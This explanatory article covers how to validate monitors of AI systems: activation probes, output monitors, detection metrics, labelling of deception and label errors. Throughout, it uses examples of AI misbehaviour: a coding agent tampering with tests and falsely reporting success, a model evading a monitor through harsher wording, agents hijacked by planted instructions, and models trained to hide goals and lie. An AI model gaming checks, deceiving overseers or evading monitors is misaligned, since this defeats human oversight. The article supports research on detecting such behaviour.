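# Validating the signals used to monitor AI systems

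## What monitoring signals are and what they stand for

Companies that deploy AI systems watch them for conduct they want to prevent, such as an agent cheating on its task or a customer seeking help with a cyberattack. Monitoring a system means collecting data while it runs and using the data to decide whether someone should step in. The data rarely show directly whether the conduct occurred. For example, a log may contain every command an agent typed without showing whether the agent was cheating. Developers therefore use the data to compute a score, called a signal, that estimates what they cannot observe directly. The quantity or event a signal estimates is its target, and the actual value of the target in a given case is the ground truth. A signal becomes a monitor once the developer adds a rule for raising an alarm, such as sending any case that scores above a cut-off to a human reviewer.

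An invented example illustrates these terms. A software company uses a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own, for 100,000 tasks a week. The company uses automated tests to decide whether a task counts as finished. In 0.5% of tasks, or 500 a week, the agent tampers with those tests, for example by deleting a failing check or rewriting the expected answer to match its own faulty output. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents classifiers for much the same behaviour in real models. Reward hacking is the general name for earning credit by gaming the check instead of doing the work.

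The company could in principle look for the 500 cases by hand. If a reviewer needs fifteen minutes per task to read the changes, rerun the original tests and judge whether an edit to a test was legitimate, checking every task would take 25,000 hours a week, the full working time of 625 people. Sampling would take less time, but tampering is so rare that 200 randomly chosen tasks would contain one case on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none.

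Other targets are hard to verify however much effort goes into it. Some outcomes arrive late, as when a customer hits a bug months after the agent disabled the test that would have caught it. Other targets are inside the model, and the transcript may not show whether an agent meant to mislead its user or had misread the instructions. Nobody can test a model in every situation it will meet, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives this as the reason for relying on proxies.

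The same constraints apply to machine learning generally. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, lists delayed labels and unavailable outcomes among the limits on what a monitor can establish. One of its examples is prediction drift, a change in the distribution of a model's outputs. An operator can measure drift without labels, but drift alone does not show that the predictions have become worse. The review also suggests that developers often don't check whether a signal tracks what it stands for. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation of it, and only nine evaluate it in live production.

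### Activation probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each of its layers the model represents every token by a long list of numbers, the activation vector, written h. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these vectors as its input. In the simplest version it consists of a list of weights w, as long as h, and a constant b, and it computes

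s = w·h + b,

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. With only three entries, h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −0.5 give s = 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6. Geometrically, w picks out a direction among the activations, and s grows as h lies further along it.

To find w and b, developers run labelled examples through the model, save the activations at one layer and fit the weights that best separate the two classes. This doesn't change the monitored model. Developers choose the layer empirically. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) use one from the middle of the model. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) chose layer 31 of 80 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B by cross-validation, which compares layers on data held out from the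 fitting.

A probe gives each token in a task its own score, perhaps thousands in all, but the alarm rule needs a single number. Combining the scores into one number is called pooling, and the choice of method matters a good deal. Suppose a coding task runs to 10,000 tokens. The 20 tokens in which the agent tampers with a test each score 5, and all the others score −1. The mean is about −0.99, which is barely distinguishable from that of a clean task. The maximum is 5, but it depends on a single token, and a longer transcript has more chances to contain a stray high score. Developers also use methods that fall between these extremes, which include the highest average over a sliding window and an "attention" average whose weights the probe learns.

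No pooling rule works best in every case. McKenzie and colleagues tried to detect conversations with high stakes for someone, and got their best results with the mean and two weighted averages, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. Kramár and colleagues tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They found that attention-weighted averages raised too many false alarms on long inputs, so they used a maximum instead.

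Finally, a sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−s), turns the pooled score into a number between 0 and 1, and the monitor raises an alarm if that number exceeds a threshold τ. The whole procedure adds very little computation, since the model has to compute its activations anyway. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that it takes about a millionth of the computation of language-model monitors with similar performance. This efficiency is much of the appeal for a company with heavy traffic, and Google DeepMind already runs probes of this kind in its Gemini models.

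### Output monitors

An output monitor works from the transcript: what the model wrote, which tools it called, what those tools returned and, in some set-ups, the reasoning the model wrote down before acting. The developer passes this text to a second model, which returns a score or a verdict.

One way to build that second model is to train it for the task. McKenzie and colleagues replaced the final layer of a language model, which predicts the next word, with a classification layer and trained the whole model on labelled examples. It is more common to prompt a general-purpose model. Kramár and colleagues append the text to a fixed set of instructions and extract a yes or no from the reply. McKenzie and colleagues also prompt a model, but they get a graded score by comparing the likelihoods it assigns to two continuations, one calling the conversation high-stakes and the other low-stakes.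 If the log-likelihoods are −1.2 for high-stakes and −3.4 for low-stakes, the high-stakes score is 1/(1 + e^−2.2), or about 0.90.

When a monitor outputs a graded score, a developer can make it stricter or more lenient by moving the threshold. The developer can adjust a monitor that answers only yes or no just by changing the wording of its instructions.

Output monitors are expensive. Kramár and colleagues estimate that reviewing all traffic with a model as capable as the monitored one could double the cost of running it. Many output monitors also review actions only after they happen. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes an arrangement in which a monitor reviews transcripts of completed actions, and human reviewers then judge the actions it flags and decide how to respond. Such a monitor can trigger an investigation or a repair, but it cannot stop the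 action it has flagged.

### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose the fictitious company attaches a probe to its coding agent and sets a threshold at which the probe flags 80% of the tasks with tampering and 2% of the clean ones. A week's tasks would then divide as follows.

| | Tampered | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 1,990 | 2,390 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 97,510 | 97,610 |
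| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the monitor flags, 400 out of 500. Specificity is the share of clean cases that it does not flag, 97,510 out of 99,500, or 98%. The false-alarm rate is one minus specificity. The base rate is how often the target occurs in the traffic, here 0.5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true ones, 400 out of 2,390, or 16.7%. A reviewer who works through the week's alarms will find about five clean tasks for every one that involves tampering, and will not see the other 100 cases of tampering.

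Precision depends on the base rate p as well as on the monitor:

precision = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p)).

If tampering became ten times rarer, the same probe at the same threshold would have a precision of about 2%. On a test set with equal numbers of tampered and clean tasks, its precision would be 97.6%. Such balanced test sets are common, and McKenzie and colleagues used one, but precision measured on them is almost useless for predicting precision on the workload that reviewers will face. Accuracy is also misleading, because at the original tampering rate the probe classifies 97.9% of tasks correctly, while a monitor that never flagged anything would classify 99.5% correctly.

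All these figures except the base rate depend on the chosen threshold. To describe a signal without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. For example, suppose two tampered tasks score 0.9 and 0.6, and three clean ones score 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. The tampered task scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, ties in one and scores lower in one, so the AUROC is 4.5/6 = 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

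A signal can have a high AUROC and still be useless as an alarm. If 6% of clean tasks score above every tampered task and the other 94% score below every one, the AUROC is 0.94. But a company that can tolerate false alarms on at most 5% of clean tasks must set its threshold among those high-scoring clean tasks, above every tampered task, so it will catch no tampering.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested a probe on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain planted instructions meant to hijack an agent. The probe had to predict from the agent's activations whether the agent would carry out those instructions. It reached an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold that Gao had fixed beforehand to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did carry them out. Gao's plan had called for at least 40 such cases, so the exact result deserves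 some caution. The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues showed the same pattern in milder form. It averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, but with false alarms held to 1% it detected 43% of high-stakes conversations, against 55% for the best language-model monitor.

### Ranking, calibration and validity

AUROC measures how well a signal ranks tasks: how often a task that involves tampering scores above a clean one. It doesn't measure calibration, which is whether scores can be read as probabilities. If a signal is calibrated, about 90% of the tasks that score near 0.9 involve tampering. A signal can have either property without the other. Halving every score leaves the AUROC unchanged but halves the implied probabilities. A signal that gave every task a score of 0.005 would match the company's base rate and so be calibrated, but it couldn't distinguish one task from another.

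Miscalibration is easier for a developer to repair than poor ranking. *proxymate* (2026), which sets out checks for many kinds of proxy estimates, recommends correcting miscalibrated scores with a curve fitted to labelled cases. It offers no such adjustment for poor ranking, which requires the developer to retrain or replace the signal.

Validity concerns what the signal responds to. Suppose the coding agent tampers mostly on tasks where the tests have already failed several times. A probe that responded only to repeated test failures would then rank tasks well, and after a correction its scores could also match the observed frequencies of tampering. But the probe would raise many false alarms on difficult tasks that the agent handled honestly, and it would miss the tampering if the agent started to tamper on easy tasks.

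This failure is harder to notice than the others because it doesn't show up in the usual metrics, AUROC and calibration. Both depend only on scores and labels, which could be identical for a probe that detects tampering and one that detects failing tests. To tell the probes apart, a developer has to find or construct cases where one occurs without the other.

Psychologists have dealt with tests that measure something other than what was intended since at least the 1950s, and *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) traces the concept of discriminant validity to their work on mental tests. In AI monitoring, the problem often comes from the training data. When McKenzie and colleagues first asked a language model to write high-stakes and low-stakes examples, the results relied too heavily on particular words, so a probe trained on them might have learned little more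 than vocabulary. They changed how they generated the examples and discarded those that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by words such as "minor" or "trivial".

Some researchers guard against this in their acceptance rules. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) required a probe to reach an AUROC of at least 0.65, which is a low bar, and to beat both the results from randomly shuffled labels and a classifier that used only the words of the prompt. A probe that passes is less likely to be detecting only the prompt's wording, but it could still be tracking something else that correlates with the target.

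Gao grades the claims a developer can make about a probe by the evidence they require. Good ranking on held-out data supports only the claim that the probe can extract the information from the activations. To claim predictive value, the developer must also show that the probe improves on a competitive monitor that uses what was observable at the same moment. Claiming a valid alarm requires further evidence, including a threshold fixed in advance on independent data and a measurement of the false alarms it produces. Gao audited probes in four settings, and none met the requirements for a valid alarm.

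### Two senses of "heterogeneous"

Developers often combine different kinds of monitoring signals. A probe takes little enough compute to run on everything, and a language model can examine the cases that look doubtful. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how OpenAI layers activation probes, a model-based reviewer and investigative agents. The outputs of such a system do not share a scale, so a probe score of 0.7 cannot be compared directly with a reviewer's verdict of "suspicious", and the two may not measure quite the same thing.

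The word also applies to a single signal whose relation to its target varies with context. The 80% sensitivity of the company's probe could be an average of 95% on tasks in one programming language and 35% on tasks in another, if three quarters of the tampering happened in the first. The same score may also imply different probabilities for different users or after a model update, so *proxymate* recommends methods that enforce calibration within subgroups as well as overall. A well-known version of this problem occurs in recidivism prediction, where arrest records stand in for offences and critics have asked whether an arrest is equally good evidence of an offence for people of different races. If it is not, a score that predicts arrests accurately for everyone can still be wrong about who offends.

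## Defining the target and obtaining labels for it

To validate a signal, a developer needs cases in which someone has already determined whether the target occurred. Each recorded finding is called a label. Every validation metric, from sensitivity to AUROC, measures how well the signal matches the labels, so errors in the labels distort the metrics. The reliability of the labels depends largely on the kind of target.

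Some targets are events that a computer executed, such as a change to a file or a transfer of data. Logs record these events, and a program can often produce the labels. Other targets are judgements under a written policy, such as whether a conversation is high-stakes. Logs don't record these judgements, but reviewers who share a definition can compare their verdicts and tighten the wording where they disagree. The hardest targets to label are states that an observer attributes to the model, such as an intention to deceive. Reviewers may all agree about what a model intended and still be wrong, and there may be no further record that would correct them.

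The software company with the coding agent could choose a target of any of these kinds. "Tampered with tests" is close to an event. It means that the agent changed a test without a reason in the request, and that the finished code fails the original test. A program can rerun the original tests, so a reviewer only has to read the request. "A reviewer would object" is a judgement that depends on the policy and on what the reviewer sees. "Meant to cheat" is an attributed state. The labels for these three targets differ even in ordinary cases.

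| What the agent did | Tampered with tests | Meant to cheat | A reviewer would object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted a failing test and reported that everything passed | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Deleted a failing test that it mistook for a duplicate | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rewrote an expected answer to match faulty output, with a comment that satisfied the reviewer | Yes | Probably | No |
| Left the tests alone but wrote code that works only on the tested inputs | No | Probably | Yes |
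| Tried to overwrite a test, lacked permission, then solved the task properly | No | Probably | Perhaps |

Suppose that 60 of the week's 500 cases of tampering were honest mistakes, and that the agent also cheated in 240 tasks without changing a test. The target "meant to cheat" then has 680 true cases, made up of 440 cases of deliberate tampering and 240 of other cheating. If the company's probe flags 80% of the deliberate tampering and 2% of the other cheating, it catches about 357 of the 680. Its sensitivity is 52% for this target and 80% for tampering, at the same threshold on the same traffic.

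The company should choose its target according to what it would do after an alarm. If it would restore the test and rerun the task, it needs to know only about the event, but if it would withdraw the model for deliberately deceiving its users, it needs evidence about intention. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, makes a similar distinction for lie detectors. Under what it calls the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among several and can be useful even if it responds to misbehaviour in general. Under the strong hope, a detector supports confident claims about what a model believes, so the labels it is tested on have to establish belief.

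### Why strategic deception is hard to label

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the labelled examples they would need to validate a detector of strategic deception. They define strategic deception as systematic attempts to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome, and they distinguish it from simpler kinds using a scale adapted from research on animals. The lowest level is passive deception, such as a stick insect's camouflage, which the insect cannot switch off. Conditioned deception responds to circumstances but needs no model of another mind, as when an opossum plays dead under threat or a dog whines at the door because whining has led to playtime. Complex or tactical deception is an action taken because of its effect on what someone else believes, such as a bluff in poker,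 and is the only kind that counts as strategic.

The first of Smith and colleagues' three labelling problems is telling a reflex from a strategy. In one experiment they discuss, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities and penalising it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to conceal its reasons, or training may have left it with a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a habit, but the summaries fit both explanations. They also suspect that models which modify tests to get a pass are mostly acting on reflex, so the coding company could have 500 clear cases of tampering a week without any being strategic deception.

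Role-play causes a different ambiguity. Researchers often induce deception by giving a model a fictional role, but a model that says something false in character may not be trying to deceive anyone. In one scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, which MASK would count as dishonest, but it also described its own rigid posture and unwavering gaze, as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues asked models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use, all but the smallest rated most groups of MASK prompts far less plausible than prompts from real applications. Gemini often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. The question may have drawn the models' attention to the prompts' artificiality, so these answers are weak evidence of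 what a model assumes while it is playing a role.

They raise the same doubt about a widely used insider-trading scenario, in which a model plays a trading bot called Alpha, trades on a tip and then lies to its boss. In an early version of another data set, a user asks a multiple-choice question about a virus, says that the right answer will help to build a weapon and demands a single letter in reply. The labelling rule counts a wrong letter as deception if the model answers correctly in other contexts. Yet Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then said it had done so deliberately. It seems to have been trying to refuse within the required format, since a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to admit that its answer was wrong. The data set's creators have since made the prompt less heavy-handed.

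A prompt can also change what the model believes, so that a statement that looks like a lie is sincere. Smith and colleagues used a system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation, to tell Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. If labels were based on what Gemini says without that prompt, "I am Qwen" would be labelled a lie. But telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing rarely brought back its usual identity, whereas the same sentence almost always did so after a MASK scenario. The sentence also worked when the prompt had said "pretend you are Qwen", which counts against the idea that Gemini was merely obeying its instructions. Smith and colleagues conclude that a plausible prompt can alter a belief. But they observed only behaviour, and a very persistent performance would look much the same.

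All three problems come from the way observers infer mental states. An observer who knows what an animal wants can infer its beliefs from its actions. A language model's wants and beliefs are both uncertain, and in plain conversation its only actions are the statements whose sincerity is in question.

### Ways round the problem

Smith and colleagues examine five workarounds. One is to take labels from the reasoning a model writes before it answers. When a model writes there that it intends to mislead the user, the label is rarely in doubt, and current models struggle to deceive in complicated ways without writing out a plan. However, deception that doesn't appear in the written reasoning gets the label "honest". Validating a detector on these labels therefore can't show whether it detects deception in general or only deception that the model has put into words, and more capable models may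 stop putting it into words.

Researchers can also fine-tune a model to hold a known belief and to lie about it, often by training it on invented documents that present the belief as true. They still have to check that the training worked. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) summarises results from Slocum and colleagues, who found that some implanted beliefs behave much like real knowledge but that beliefs contradicting basic facts about the world remain brittle. Training the model to conceal the belief makes it even harder to confirm that the model holds it.

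Studying agents in realistic work gives better evidence, since an agent's actions can contradict its words. But its actions also have more possible explanations, and current models may never deceive strategically in such settings. Another option is to train a detector on simple deception and hope that it generalises. Smith and colleagues accept that it might, but object that nobody could demonstrate this without labelled cases of strategic deception, which are missing.

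One proposal for future work needs no label for each case. Two equally skilled players compete in a game that rewards lying, so each should win half the time. If one player wins more often after receiving the detector's output, the detector provides useful information. Researchers would have to vary the game, because a detector could succeed by recognising which role a player had drawn.

The remaining workaround is to replace deception with a narrower target, namely whether the model stated something it believes to be false. Researchers have since taken this workaround further than the others.

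### How far a narrower target helps

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, adopt this target and call it a knowing falsehood. The definition does not require intent, and it excludes statements that are misleading but true. They accept any of three grounds for saying that a model believes something: the conversation contains clear evidence for it; the model says it once the experimenter removes a pressure to say otherwise; or the model performs well on training data that it could not have mastered without that belief.

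The first ground gives the cleanest labels. If a coding agent's log shows three failing tests and the agent then writes that all tests passed, anyone can label the falsehood from the transcript, and the same label applies to any competent model. Hollinsworth and colleagues call such cases contextual falsehoods and assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a knowing falsehood. *The Point of No Return* (2026) gets labels similarly from five games and negotiations in which lying is advantageous but no prompt asks for it. The experimenters specify the full state of each environment, so a program can determine whether the model's action was deceptive.

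For monitoring, this substantially answers Smith and colleagues, but the new target doesn't cover everything the old one did. An agent that deletes a failing test has stated no falsehood if it then says nothing, or if it accurately reports that all the remaining tests pass. Hollinsworth and colleagues deal with silent actions by adding a question after each step, such as whether the agent did anything the user had not asked for. They supply the answers "yes" and "no" themselves and compare the probe's scores for the two. On SHADE-Arena, where some agents are instructed to pursue a hidden side task, this method reached an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The result shows that a probe for falsehoods can help find unwanted actions, but it doesn't show that the agent was lying when it acted, because the model did not choose either answer.

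Role-play also complicates labelling, but researchers can settle by definition whether it counts as lying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as its default assistant. They sampled five answers to each question under an ordinary prompt and dropped any question on which the assistant disagreed with the facts. If the model then plays a flat-earther and says that the Earth is flat, they label the statement a lie. Cooney and colleagues would not, if the role had led the model to adopt the belief sincerely. Von Klinski and colleagues justify their rule by the harm to users, who receive the same false content whatever the model believes at the time. The rule is reproducible, but a detector could pass their test by recovering the assistant's usual view, without being able to recognise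 insincerity.

The reply is weakest where the disputed fact is about the model itself. If a model denies having a hidden goal, the denial is a lie only if the model has the goal and knows it, and a researcher cannot determine either from the transcript. Cooney and colleagues describe the problem as circular, since labeling the denial a lie requires first establishing the hidden belief, which is itself a form of lie detection. The test cases are therefore limited to lies that researchers can already detect by some method.

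Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to conceal something, and found little evidence that most of them held the intended beliefs. One model, trained to think that its user was a woman, still assumed the user was a man in 23% of test cases. Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models of their own, keeping only training examples in which the written reasoning clearly showed the belief. They tested some of these models on new tasks where the belief mattered indirectly, such as translating a sentence whose grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The better pair of gender models acted on the belief in 78% of cases. On questions about the hidden behaviour, two probes and a classifier based on answer probabilities had median balanced accuracies (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of only 0.50 to 0.65. A language model that read the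 reasoning reached 0.82, but they attribute part of its lead to having selected for beliefs that were legible in the reasoning.

Hollinsworth and colleagues later reported much better results in this setting. With the reasoning removed, their probe separated false denials of a hidden goal from identically worded true ones with an AUROC of 99.5%. The probe was trained on contextual falsehoods and not on these models, so it probably did not just recognise traces of their special training. This makes it more credible that the models represent the denial as false. However, the labels are still based on what the training was meant to instil, and the probe may detect something that only correlates with falsehood.

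### Errors in the labels

Even when the target is well defined, reviewers can mislabel tasks, and if the target is rare, a small error rate can make most of the positive labels wrong. Suppose the company's reviewer recognises 90% of tampered tasks and wrongly labels 1% of clean ones as tampered. Over a week's traffic, that would produce 450 correct labels of tampering and 995 wrong ones, because there are so many more clean tasks. Less than a third of the 1,445 tasks labelled "tampered" would actually have been tampered with.

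If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the probe's, then among the 1,445 tasks the reviewer labelled as tampered, the probe flags 80% of the 450 that were tampered and 2% of the 995 that were clean. That is about 380 tasks, so its measured sensitivity is 380/1,445, or 26%. Even a perfect monitor would have a measured sensitivity of only 31%, because it would flag only the 450. The measured specificity is almost right. On a test set with equal numbers of tampered and clean tasks, the same reviewer would make the probe's measured specificity too low but barely change its measured sensitivity.

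| | True value | Measured at a 0.5% base rate | Measured on a balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 26% | 79% |
| Specificity | 98% | 98% | 91% |

In the balanced set, the 10% of tampered tasks that the reviewer missed make up a sizeable part of the "clean" group. The probe correctly flags most of them, but these flags count as false alarms.

If the company knows the reviewer's error rates, it can correct for them. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, set out the algebra for language models that judge whether answers are correct, and it applies equally to human reviewers. Let θ be the true share of positive cases, q the share with a positive label, s the labeller's sensitivity and α its false-positive rate. Then

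q = sθ + α(1 − θ), and so θ = (q − α)/(s − α).

With s = 0.90, α = 0.01 and q = 0.01445, θ is 0.005, or 500 tampered tasks. About 380 of the 2,390 flagged tasks have a positive label, and applying the same formula to the flagged tasks gives 400 tampered ones. Dividing 400 by 500 recovers the true sensitivity of 80%.

A small error in α can make the correction badly wrong when the base rate is low. If the company believed that α was 1.2% instead of 1%, it would estimate 276 tampered tasks in all and 396 among the flagged ones, which implies an impossible sensitivity of 143% for the probe. To estimate α to within 0.2 percentage points with 95% confidence, the company would need to test the reviewer on about 9,500 tasks known to be clean. Checking every positive label again by a slower method takes less work. If that removed all 995 wrong labels, the probe would have flagged 360 of the remaining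 450 tasks, which is 80% again.

Both repairs assume that the reviewer and the probe make unrelated mistakes. If subtle edits escaped both, and the probe missed all 50 cases that the reviewer missed, the probe would appear to catch 400 of 450, or 89%. This risk is acute when a language model supplies the labels, because the labeller and an output monitor may be similar models that read the same text. The validation then measures agreement with the labeller. Smith and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, a language model tested against its own verdicts scores 100% by definition.

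Smith and colleagues compared MASK's labels with those of a language model that read each whole transcript, and the two often disagreed. In one scenario, an assistant at a church admitted that the staff knew about rodents but invented reassuring details about where the rodents were. MASK labelled the answer honest because it checks each answer against a single statement, in this case that the staff knew. The language model labelled it a lie, and Smith and colleagues frequently agreed with the language model in such cases. But if they had adopted its verdicts as the labels, it would have been useless as a baseline for probes to beat.

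A low reported error rate needs the same scrutiny. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of their labels are wrong, but they treat the verdicts of another language model, Claude Fable 5, as the truth. The estimate therefore misses any errors that Claude Fable 5 shares with the models used to filter the data. An error rate of 0.74% would matter little on their balanced data, but if the company's labeller mislabelled the same proportion of clean tasks, it would produce 736 false labels a week, more than the number of real cases.

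High overall agreement can be equally uninformative. Choi and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers on an exam benchmark correctly 84% of the time. GPT-5.5 had answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have done almost as well. They also calculated that estimating GPT-5.5's accuracy with this judge would take four times as many human labels as checking a random sample directly.

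Human judgments are not a safe source of labels for deception, because unaided people often do no better than chance at spotting lies. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 289 reports on programs that try to detect human lies from words alone. Only 36 of the reports, about 12%, used statements that researchers could verify, such as descriptions of an object or a video. In the most common design, researchers told some participants to lie and others to be truthful, but had little control over what they actually said.

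Those unverifiable labels were associated with higher accuracy. In a statistical model that adjusted for other differences between studies, predicted accuracy was 82.2% with verifiable ground truth and 87.9% without it. Loconte and colleagues suggest that assigning people to lie separates liars from truth-tellers more cleanly than real deception would. The same could happen when a researcher prompts a language model to lie and labels its answers by the prompt. Labels inferred from plausible evidence, such as court decisions, were associated with accuracy 5.2 percentage points lower. For labels based on weak evidence, such as people's impressions, the estimated drop was 69.4 points, but nearly all of those labels came from one kind of online data, so we can't conclude much from it about the labels themselves. These are associations across studies that differ in many ways, but they undercut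 the common assumption that poor labels can only make a detector look worse.

### Choices to fix before collecting data

The first step is to define the target in a written rule, with examples of what counts and what doesn't. In its rule, the coding company would state whether a failed attempt counts, and whether code that works only on the tested inputs counts or belongs to a separate target. If the company decides these questions after seeing the probe's scores, it can easily favour the probe.

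The company also has to decide when to read the signal and which steps each label covers. Suppose the agent tampers at step 40 of a 50-step task. If all 50 steps are labelled "tampered", a probe that doesn't fire during the first 39 will look insensitive, even though no tampering had happened yet. Hollinsworth and colleagues label each step separately. They mark the first step towards the side task and every later step as positive, and earlier steps as negative. To predict tampering before it occurs, a company would instead need labels that record whether it happens later in the task. A label may draw on evidence that arrives afterwards, such as a customer's bug report, but the signal may use only what was available when the company read it.

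Labels should come from a source that is as independent of the signal as is practical. Rerunning the original tests is better than asking a language model whether the transcript looks suspicious, particularly when the monitor under test is also a language model. Reviewers should not see the scores, and two reviewers should label some of the tasks independently. Their disagreements show where the rules are unclear, but two reviewers who agree may have made the same mistake.

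Some cases will remain doubtful, and dropping them makes the test easier. Suppose 100 of the 500 tampered tasks are hard to judge, and the probe flags 40 of those and 360 of the other 400. Its sensitivity is 80% on all 500 but 90% if the company discards the doubtful ones. The company can decide in advance to send doubtful cases to a slower check and, if any stay unresolved, to calculate its results twice, once counting them as tampered and once as clean.

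## Testing whether an activation probe follows its target

Suppose that, in one week at the software company, the tests failed at least three times in 400 of the 500 tampered tasks and in 1,990 of the 99,500 clean ones. A probe that detected only repeated failure would flag 80% of the tampered tasks and 2% of the clean ones, the same rates as the company's probe. Testing the company's probe on another week's tasks wouldn't reveal whether it detects tampering or only repeated failure, because the two would occur together there too.

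Repeated failure is a confounder in this example because it is correlated with the target and the probe may follow it instead. To find out which one the probe follows, the company has to split the tasks by whether the tests failed repeatedly.

| Tasks in the week | Flagged by a probe for tampering | Flagged by a probe for repeated failure |
|---|---|---|
| 400 tampered, repeated failures | 320 | 400 |
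| 100 tampered, no repeated failures | 80 | 0 |
| 1,990 clean, repeated failures | 40 | 1,990 |
| 97,510 clean, no repeated failures | 1,950 | 0 |

If each probe gives only a yes or a no, both have an AUROC of 0.89 over the whole week. On the two middle rows, where either failure or tampering occurred, but not both, the tampering probe's AUROC is still 0.89 and the failure probe's is 0.

Training can produce the wrong probe even when the model represents the target clearly. One simple method, difference-in-means, sets the probe's weights to the average activations of the tampered examples minus the average activations of the clean ones. Imagine that tampering adds (1, 0) to the activations and repeated failure adds (0, 2). If every tampered training example follows repeated failures and no clean one does, the weights are (1, 2). The probe then separates the training examples perfectly, scoring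 tampered ones 5 and clean ones 0. But it scores an honest task with repeated failures 4 and tampering without them only 1.

Slightly weakening the link between failures and tampering may not be enough to correct the ranking. If failures precede 90% of the tampered examples and 10% of the clean ones, the weights are (1, 1.6), and the honest task still scores higher, by 3.2 to 1. If failures are equally common in both groups, the weights are (1, 0), and the honest task correctly scores lower.

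### Truth probes that invert

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows the same ambiguity in real models. The instructions contain a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and flip for a rival. Jayabahu fitted linear probes to read the bit from the activations just before the model answers.

On ally trials, the true bit and the answer that the game prescribes are the same. A "truth probe" and a "prescribed-answer probe" fitted to those trials would have identical training data and therefore identical weights. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so for any probe

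AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B on the game until it lied on every rival trial. Across three training runs, probes fitted to ally trials alone had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials, meaning they ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. Probes fitted to both kinds of trial reached 1.000 on the same activations, so the activations still encoded the true bit.

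A low AUROC alone cannot show that the information a probe targets is gone, although a score below 0.5 can suggest that the model has learned to hide what it knows. Jayabahu cites an AUROC of 0.374 for prompted deception from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, a 2026 paper by Natarajan and colleagues, and a similar figure from models trained by reinforcement learning. The experiments do not reproduce these failures, so the failures may have other causes.

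A probe trained on ambiguous data also doesn't necessarily invert. Two models in the study gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and on those models the ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. In several of the models where the probe did invert, it inverted only in the later layers and was perfect in earlier ones.

Fitting probes to both kinds of trial has limits too. These probes had about twice as many examples, and they needed labelled lies, which a developer may not have for a model it hasn't yet caught lying. They could also be reading a stored copy of the prompt, because the prompt states the bit. In another version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe could read a stated bit by layer 4 but an inferred bit only after layer 16, which suggests that the probe for the inferred bit was reading a result the model had computed. However, no model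 deceived reliably in that version.

### Building the test

The company should first list the confounders, before it sees any results. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that attributes human-like failings to AI systems, and recommends writing down two to five other explanations for the behaviour. For the coding agent, these might be repeated failures, long tasks, any edit to a test file, and an instruction that permits such edits. The company can then measure how well each one separates its existing labelled cases.

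For every confounder that separates true cases from clean ones well, the company needs true cases without the confounder and clean cases with it. For repeated failure, it could collect 50 easy tasks in which the agent deletes a test at the first attempt, and 50 hard ones in which the agent fails five times and carries on honestly. The two groups should match in length, programming language and wording. A probe that follows its intended target would flag about 40 of the first 50 and one of the second, while a probe that follows repeated failure would flag none of the first and all of the second. A hundred tasks are plenty to tell these two probes apart, but detecting a probe that responds to a mixture of the target and repeated failure would need more tasks.

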